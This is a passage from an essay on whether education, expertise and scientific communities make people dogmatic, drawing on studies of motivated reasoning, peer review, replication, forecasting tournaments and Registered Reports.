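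That habit alone can produce a wider gap among numerate people. Suppose everyone looks at the table, reaches the tempting wrong answer, and checks it only if it seems surprising. The percentages below are invented.

| | Correct if they check | Correct if they don't check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High numeracy | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Low numeracy | 35% | 20% | 15 points |

Both groups check under the same conditions, so neither is more biased. The numerate have a wider gap only because they are more likely to find the mistake when they check. This still isn't ideal reasoning, since the question was what the table showed, not whether gun control works. But physicists measuring constants have the same fault of checking only surprising results, and it has little to do with group loyalty.

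Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand tried to separate the two explanations in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). In three studies, they measured what people already believed about an issue and which party they supported. Party loyalty affected people's reasoning even after the researchers allowed for prior beliefs, but no more among sophisticated thinkers than among others. Prior beliefs, however, tended to influence the sophisticated thinkers more.

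Relying on prior beliefs can be reasonable or dogmatic, depending on how good the beliefs are and how much contrary evidence it would take to change them. A doctor who doubts a single study claiming that a well-tested vaccine doesn't work is using what she knows, but she would be dogmatic if she still doubted the claim after twenty careful studies supported it. Experiments that show people only one table can't distinguish reasonable reliance on prior beliefs from dogmatism. Prior beliefs may also come from party loyalty, for example if people learned most of what they know about guns from politicians they support. Controlling for prior beliefs may therefore hide some of the influence of loyalty.

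### Education and polarised beliefs

Surveys of real opinions show that political opponents can be further apart in their views when they are educated than when they are uneducated. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff examined this in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics* (2017). They studied six topics using the General Social Survey, which interviews a representative sample of Americans.

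| Topic | Did beliefs differ by political or religious identity? | Were educated people more polarised? |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Both | Yes |
| The Big Bang | Both | Yes |
| Human evolution | Both | Yes |
| Climate change | Political only | Yes |
| Genetically modified food | Little sign of either | No clear pattern |
| Nanotechnology | Little sign of either | No clear pattern |

The same was true of people who had studied more science or knew more scientific facts, so education doesn't always bring people closer to what scientists think. Education seems to go with polarisation where political or religious groups have already taken sides. There was little disagreement to widen over nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

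One explanation is that educated people are better at defending their group's beliefs. Another is that they follow the news more closely and so know what those beliefs are. A less educated conservative may never have heard that conservatives tend to doubt climate change. If the second explanation is right, education leaves people better informed about their own side but no more stubborn.

Random answers could also account for part of the difference. Suppose 80% of one party and 40% of the other accept some scientific claim, whatever their education. If 40% of the less educated people in each party don't understand the question and pick one of two answers at random, the survey will record 68% and 44% acceptance among the less educated. Their gap will be 24 points instead of 40, so the educated will look more polarised even though their opinions are no further apart. Drummond and Fischhoff's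 data also don't follow people over time, so they don't show that anyone's views changed during their education.

Well-read people who disagree strongly may still be open to persuasion, and people may be dogmatic about views they share. To test whether education makes people dogmatic, researchers would need to give educated and less educated people good evidence against their views and see who changes their mind.

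### Do experts feel entitled to be dogmatic?

Seeing themselves as experts might make people dogmatic, even if education and intelligence don't. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015), in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, proposed that people allow experts to be more closed-minded than novices, so those who come to see themselves as experts feel they have earned the right to be closed-minded. The researchers call this the earned dogmatism effect, and all six of their experiments supported it.

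Part of the theory fits other evidence well. Readers of the stories about Jamie and his robot thought him less arrogant for rejecting advice when he knew more than the person giving it. The claim that *feeling* expert changes how people think is harder to test. In some of the experiments, the researchers used quizzes to change how expert participants felt, much as Atir and colleagues did in their study of invented place names, and then measured how open-minded they were.

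Two of the team, posting as Open-Minded_Experts, discussed the work on Reddit in 2015 in *Science AMA Series*. They said they had measured open-mindedness with a short questionnaire because behaviour is much harder to measure in large online studies. People were asked, for example, whether they tune out opinions they disagree with. So a person who has just done well on a quiz may describe herself as less open-minded without being any harder to persuade. She may also be more willing to admit to being firm if she believes that experts are entitled to be.

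The researchers also said that the effect could be "humbled ignorance" instead of earned dogmatism. An easy quiz may make people more closed-minded by making them feel expert, or a hard quiz may make them more willing to listen by reminding them how little they know. Comparing the two quizzes alone can't show which one changed people, and only earned dogmatism would support the popular claim that success makes people dogmatic.

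They didn't think closed-mindedness was always a fault, either. Experts have often heard the objections before and are more likely to be right, so they may lose less by not listening. An astronomer who won't spend an evening listening to someone who thinks the Earth is flat is unlikely to miss anything, even though she would count as closed-minded on this questionnaire.

In 2018 Robert Calin-Jageman published direct replications of the experiments, concluding in the title that the effect "occurs only with some manipulations of expertise". Some of the original ways of making people feel expert did not make them more closed-minded in the replications. If feeling expert were enough to make people dogmatic, it shouldn't matter much how the feeling arose. The failures suggest that the original results depended partly on the methods used, or that some were due to chance.

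Ottati and colleagues' experiments also changed people's sense of their own expertise for only a few minutes, which is very different from spending a career as an expert. A professor has had decades of people deferring to her, which might make her much more dogmatic than an easy quiz would. But she has probably also had referees reject her papers and seen colleagues abandon theories they were once sure of, which might make her less dogmatic.

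## How do expert communities respond when challenged?

A stubborn expert does limited harm as long as her colleagues can ignore her. A whole field that won't listen does more, because its members also decide whose work gets published and funded. The physicist Max Planck thought such resistance was normal in science. He wrote in his autobiography that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents change their minds.

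People cite Planck for two ideas: that established scientists don't change their minds, and that their position lets them hold back people who think differently. There is little evidence that age makes minds so rigid. The evidence that eminent scientists keep newcomers away is better, though many of them may do so unintentionally.

### Are older scientists the last to accept a new theory?

Planck's own example fits his claim badly. He was complaining about how physicists had received his early work on thermodynamics, but the sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988 that, by Planck's own account, they changed their minds in not much more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped Planck's side win the argument, was fourteen years older.

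In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the claim on British scientists' response to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859. The few who still rejected evolution after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. But among the large majority who accepted it by 1869, older scientists took no longer to do so than younger ones. So the last opponents of a theory, who are the ones historians remember, can be old even if age makes little difference to how quickly most scientists accept it.

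How quickly biologists accepted Darwin's theory also depends on which part of it is meant. Most biologists soon agreed that species evolve, but many doubted until the 1930s that natural selection was the main cause.

Age mattered little in economic history either. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) found that year of birth explained less than 10% of the variation in historians' acceptance of cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past. That is a correlation below about .32.

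In geology, older scientists were the first to accept that the continents move. Messeri followed 96 North American earth scientists through the 1960s, when their field came to accept the idea. The few who adopted it by 1963 had been in the profession an average of 19 years longer than those who hadn't. The gap narrowed and then reversed only after 1966, when new evidence from the sea floor had made the idea respectable. Messeri argues that backing a disreputable theory is more dangerous for a young geologist without a permanent job than for an eminent one, so some of the young scientists who seemed closed-minded may have been afraid for their careers.

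The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues from such cases that the great majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. Joseph Priestley never gave up the old theory of combustion, but most chemists accepted Lavoisier's within a few years after he had fully developed it. However, these cases include only theories that won. If experts have ever permanently suppressed a correct theory, nobody knows to include it.

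### A study of 12.5 million scientists

A much larger study seems to support Planck. Haochuan Cui, James Evans and two colleagues analysed the careers of 12.5 million scientists and published the results in *Science* in 2026. They found that scientists produce less "disruptive" work and cite older work as their careers go on (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

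The figures don't support so strong a claim. The average age of a scientist's references rises by about one month for each year of their career, or about two and a half years over thirty years. If a scientist stopped reading new work altogether, it would rise by about twelve months a year.

The measure of disruption is also doubtful. It counts a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, give the example of a paper cited only three times, twice without its sources and once with them. Its score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, so it counts as disruptive even though it had almost no influence.

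Larrègue and Gingras then ranked countries using the original team's data. Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers, compared with 34.3% for India and 26.9% for China. Yet scientists in China were at about the same career stage as those in Iraq and Nigeria. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may partly measure whether authors cite local work instead of internationally known papers. In any case, a change in citation habits with age doesn't show that older scientists refuse to be persuaded.

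Older scientists may even help new ideas along. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analyzes the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946. Younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas, but the papers most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually runs the laboratory.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested whether eminent people hold their fields back by studying the deaths of 452 leading life scientists who were still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. The study compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently published with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

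After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Most of the increase came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and it was largest among papers that became highly cited.

| How often other scientists cited the paper | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
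|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3% (could be due to chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research and on ideas from elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues found that they didn't usually overturn what the star had believed, and found no sign that the stars had been defending theories that collapsed after they died. This evidence is weak, because it relies on a disruption index of the kind Larrègue and Gingras criticise.

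Few of the stars were in a position to keep rivals out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a star. The number of papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 13% after the death of a star with an above-median number of citations, compared with about 4% after the death of a less cited one.

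The stars' collaborators may have had more control. Among the most cited stars, the rise was about 14% where relatively few former collaborators had sat on grant panels, but where more had, there was no rise and perhaps a fall. These comparisons are less secure than the main result, because subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ in other ways.

These findings don't measure how stubborn anyone was. Even a generous star who welcomed criticism could deter outsiders, since few people want to race a famous laboratory to the same discovery. Some newcomers may also have taken up grants and journal space that the star's team no longer used. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, while the deaths of older ones made little difference, which again goes against Planck's remark. If rigid old scientists had been holding their fields back, their deaths should have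 had the larger effect, unless the oldest had already lost their influence.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) argues that resistance often depends more on the position and influence of established scientists than on their age.

It isn't clear that science as a whole gains from a star's death, either. The newcomers didn't publish more in total. They moved from other subjects, which lost the work they would have done there. Azoulay and colleagues also note that control by a few leaders may help researchers in a young field agree on methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks.

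### Reviewers who dislike the result

Experiments show more closely how experts treat evidence they don't like. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent versions of a short paper to 75 reviewers for a journal with a behaviourist outlook. The paper described an experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity spoils their interest in it. Behaviourists use rewards to change behaviour, so they would prefer the answer to be no. The experiment was the same in every version, but Mahoney varied the results.

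Reviewers rated the same experimental method 4.2 out of 6 on average when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they didn't. Mahoney had also accidentally left a small mistake in the paper. About 71% of the reviewers who saw unwelcome results noticed it, compared with 25% of those who saw welcome ones. These figures are rough because each version had only about 15 reviewers, but they seem to show ordinary myside bias in people whose job is to judge research fairly.

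Economists' agreement with a statement depends partly on who they think made it. In *Who Said or What Said?*, Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent writers. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, to someone outside the mainstream, or to no one. Replacing a mainstream economist's name with an outsider's lowered agreement by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Yet 82% of the participants said people should judge a statement only by its content.

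Taking account of a claim's source can be reasonable. A patient should give a surprising claim about her heart more weight if it comes from a cardiologist than from a stranger. Javdani and Chang considered this defence and concluded that their results fitted ideological bias better than unbiased reasoning about whom to trust. Most of their participants also said the source shouldn't count, which makes the defence harder to apply to them. But many of the statements were broad opinions about economics, and a reader might reasonably interpret a vague sentence differently depending on who wrote it.

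### Psychologists who changed their minds

Psychologists faced an unusually public challenge from about 2011, when large teams began repeating well-known experiments and failed to reproduce many of the original results. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), Alex McDiarmid and colleagues asked research psychologists how strong they thought certain effects were, before and after four of these projects reported their results.

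The psychologists changed their beliefs by about as much as they had predicted. They didn't become more critical of a replication when criticising it would have protected their existing beliefs. Those with a personal stake in an effect showed no sign of revising their beliefs less than others, and those who scored higher on intellectual humility revised theirs slightly more.

But they changed their estimates less than they should have if they trusted the replications. McDiarmid and colleagues calculated this from how sure each person had been beforehand and how precise the new evidence was. Suppose a psychologist thinks an effect is 0.4 standard deviations but is quite unsure, and a very large replication finds 0.05. Her new estimate should be close to 0.05, because the replication is much more precise than her earlier estimate. If she moves only to 0.2, she has given the replication some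 weight, but too little.

This is a better record than Mahoney's reviewers had. One reason may be that the replication teams announced their methods in advance and used large samples, which left less room to find fault afterwards. The psychologists were also answering a survey, so they could change their minds without consequence, which may be easier than admitting an error in a journal.

### Four months of argument about extinction

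The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether experts could persuade one another when no decisive experiment was available. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. From June to October, participants estimated the chance of various disasters, first alone, then in teams, and later in teams that mixed the two groups. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive written arguments as well as for accuracy.

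| | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% (AI specialists) |

These estimates come from the end of the tournament, after months of discussion that had barely narrowed the gap between the groups. This is odd if each group respected the other, because learning that equally able and well-informed people disagreed should have moved both some way towards the other's view. Perhaps the specialists put more trust in their knowledge of the subjects, and the superforecasters in their knowledge of how often alarming predictions turn out to be wrong. The specialists may also have been more worried from the start, since people who think extinction is likely are more inclined to study it.

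The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks on that one question. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20% and the sceptics' about 0.1%. The organisers concluded that the two sides had engaged seriously with each other's arguments. The groups' differences came from general assumptions, such as how quickly the world can change, which a few weeks of discussion couldn't settle.

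Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, but by 2026 the short-range ones could be scored, and both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Their median dates for this were 2035 and 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across this question and three others about AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of about 9%, and the specialists about 25%.

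So the specialists were less wrong about AI, but across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups' short-range forecasts were about equally accurate. People who forecast the near future well were also about as worried about extinction as the rest, so the results don't show whose long-range estimates to believe.

The misses alone aren't evidence of arrogance, since almost everyone underestimated AI in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament ended. A superforecaster who gave the gold medal a 2% chance could have been reasoning carefully from what she knew. It would be better evidence of arrogance if she saw AI win the medal ten years earlier than she predicted and didn't change any of her other AI forecasts.

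### When resistance is reasonable

Most challenges to well-tested theories are wrong. In 2011 physicists working on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported particles that seemed to travel faster than light. Nearly all their colleagues refused to believe it, and the following year the team traced the result to a badly connected cable. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011), on why some scientific ideas succeed, argues that science has to be conservative because otherwise it would keep switching to new theories.

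A reasonable person may need several experiments before accepting a challenge to an established theory. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 such challenges are right, and that an experiment supports every correct challenge and a tenth of the wrong ones. It will then support 10 correct challenges and 99 wrong ones, so a challenge that passes has a 9% chance of being right. If a second, independent experiment of the same quality also supports the challenge, the chance rises to 50%, and a third raises it to 91%.

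A scientist who still thinks the challenger is probably wrong after the first experiment is giving the evidence the weight it deserves, though she may look stubborn. If her view hasn't changed after the third experiment, she can no longer defend it this way.

The weak point of this defence is the starting figure. A colleague who began by giving the challenge one chance in 10,000 would give it only a 9% chance after all three experiments, despite reasoning correctly at every step. Whether such initial confidence is reasonable depends on how well the old theory has done. But experts, like the security officials in Friedman's survey, are often surer than they should be.

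Geologists' treatment of Alfred Wegener shows how hard it can be, even in hindsight, to judge whether experts were right to resist an idea. In the 1920s many of them attacked his theory that the continents drift, sometimes with unjustified bitterness. Wegener was right that the continents had moved, but his critics had good reason for doubt: they correctly objected that the forces he proposed were far too weak to move them. Once studies of the sea floor provided better evidence, later geologists accepted within a few years that the continents move.

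Reasonable resistance differs from arrogance less in how slowly a person changes her mind than in what would change it and how she treats the challenger. A sceptic with good reasons can say in advance what result would change her mind. She also judges a study's method as she would if the result had pleased her. Mahoney's reviewers did not do this. A reviewer can fairly doubt a paper because its conclusion is unlikely, but if she marks down the method because she dislikes the conclusion, and then rejects the conclusion because of the method, she is counting the same doubt twice.

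The chemist Linus Pauling failed on both counts. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern of atoms that, according to the textbooks, no crystal could have. Pauling said that there were no quasicrystals, only quasi-scientists. He kept proposing other explanations until he died in 1994, long after most specialists had accepted the discovery. Shechtman later won a Nobel prize for it. Pauling's first doubts were reasonable, but his contempt for Shechtman never was, and that contempt fits Johnson and colleagues' definition of arrogance.

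A field can also be more open than its members. *Thou shalt not take sides* (2015) argues that individuals may struggle to accept ideas that contradict their favourite theories, but a field must leave room for new ideas, even though most will prove very improbable. By that standard, a field can be open even if nine in ten reviewers think an idea is wrong, as long as a competent paper about it can still be published somewhere and its author can still get a job.

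### How audiences judge a cautious expert

Experts may resist a challenge because they expect to lose face by giving way, or even by admitting doubt. Listeners often take confidence as a sign of expertise, but not all of them do. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, compared high and low scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers thought highly confident advisers were more expert, while high scorers tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation allowed real certainty.

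Advisers who made several predictions also seemed more expert if their confidence varied across them, so an adviser could lower her average confidence and gain credibility. Judging advisers this way is sensible, since someone who knows which of her answers are less certain will sound more confident about some than others. But anyone can vary how confident they sound, and listeners need to see the results to know whether the variation tracks accuracy.

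Learning that advisers made a mistake can change which one people prefer. In an experiment by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007), mock jurors at first found a witness who was sure of everything more credible than one who admitted doubt about a minor detail. After learning that both witnesses were wrong about that detail, they found the one who had admitted doubt more credible. Courtrooms are unusual because a lawyer is there to expose the mistake, whereas an expert who makes confident predictions on television may never face that kind of check.

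Public demand may also reward overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Journalists may prefer confident experts, or attention may make experts more confident.

### What happens to scientists who admit a mistake

Scientists seem to fear admitting a mistake more than they need to. Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 scientists to imagine that someone had failed to replicate a published finding. The scientists overestimated how much this would damage a researcher's reputation among colleagues. They also thought better of a researcher who then admitted being wrong than of one who didn't.

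Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek (2016) found much the same in surveys of 313 researchers and nearly 5,000 American adults. People judged scientists more by how they pursued the truth and responded to a failed replication than by whether the original result was right.

Evidence from real careers is more convincing than responses to imaginary colleagues, to whom it is easy to be generous. Susan Feng Lu and colleagues (2013) found in *The Retraction Penalty* that after a journal withdrew a paper, citations to the author's earlier work fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers. There was no such fall when the authors had reported the error themselves. Their honesty may not fully explain the difference, because errors that authors report are probably more innocent than those that other people uncover. Still, these findings don't support the fear that admitting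 an error ruins a scientist's career.

Even so, few scientists do it. When Julia Rohrer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 316 researchers, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, but they rarely published these doubts. Anyone who read only their papers would think they still believed the findings, so a field can look more dogmatic than its members are.

Researchers who doubt their own past results sometimes stay silent for reasons other than cowardice. Journals have little interest in publishing a page that says an author now doubts a result from eight years ago, and writing it takes time that could go to new work. A junior scientist may also have more to lose than the averages suggest, since one withdrawn paper could be much of what she has published.

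### Can people argue more humbly?

If people resist challenges because they feel threatened, making them feel more secure should reduce their resistance. *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, the study that compared questionnaires with behaviour in a discussion, mainly tested this idea. The 303 participants, mostly students, first spent a few minutes writing. Some wrote about the value that mattered most to them and how it guided their lives. Others wrote about why they liked or disliked drinks such as tea and milk.

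They then saw eight arguments for keeping university tuition fees at £9,250 a year, and spent 15 minutes in small groups trying to agree which were strongest and weakest. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and resisted whatever the others were inclined to agree on. Linguists coded the recordings without knowing what anyone had written about. Speakers gained points for engaging with what others said, with phrases such as "okay, but", and lost points for words such as "obviously". They also lost points for agreeing with everything, because the researchers distinguished humility from servility.

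Participants who had written about their values behaved more humbly. About 61% of them scored above the average for those who had written about drinks, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect is small, and it was only just statistically significant after accounting for people in the same group influencing one another.

It is also unclear why this happened. The researchers expected the exercise to work by making people feel warmer towards others. It did increase empathy and gratitude, but those feelings didn't predict how humbly people behaved. The exercise also left people prouder, sadder and more scared.

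The exercise didn't affect how persuasive participants found the arguments, which they rated before the debate began. So it may have improved their manners without making them easier to convince, though better manners would still benefit colleagues. But the participants were students discussing fees they had already agreed to pay, and a professor defending her life's work has much more at stake. Nobody knows whether a few minutes of writing about her values would help her.

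Journals can instead rely less on reviewers' humility by changing the review procedure. Hundreds now offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge the question and method before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Under this procedure, Mahoney's reviewers couldn't have rated the method lower because they disagreed with the results, since they would have judged it before there were any.

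Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Part of that gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, or for repeating studies they already doubt. But ordinary journals can hardly be publishing a fair sample of what psychologists find. Some unwelcome results must go unpublished, whether because reviewers reject them or because researchers never submit them.
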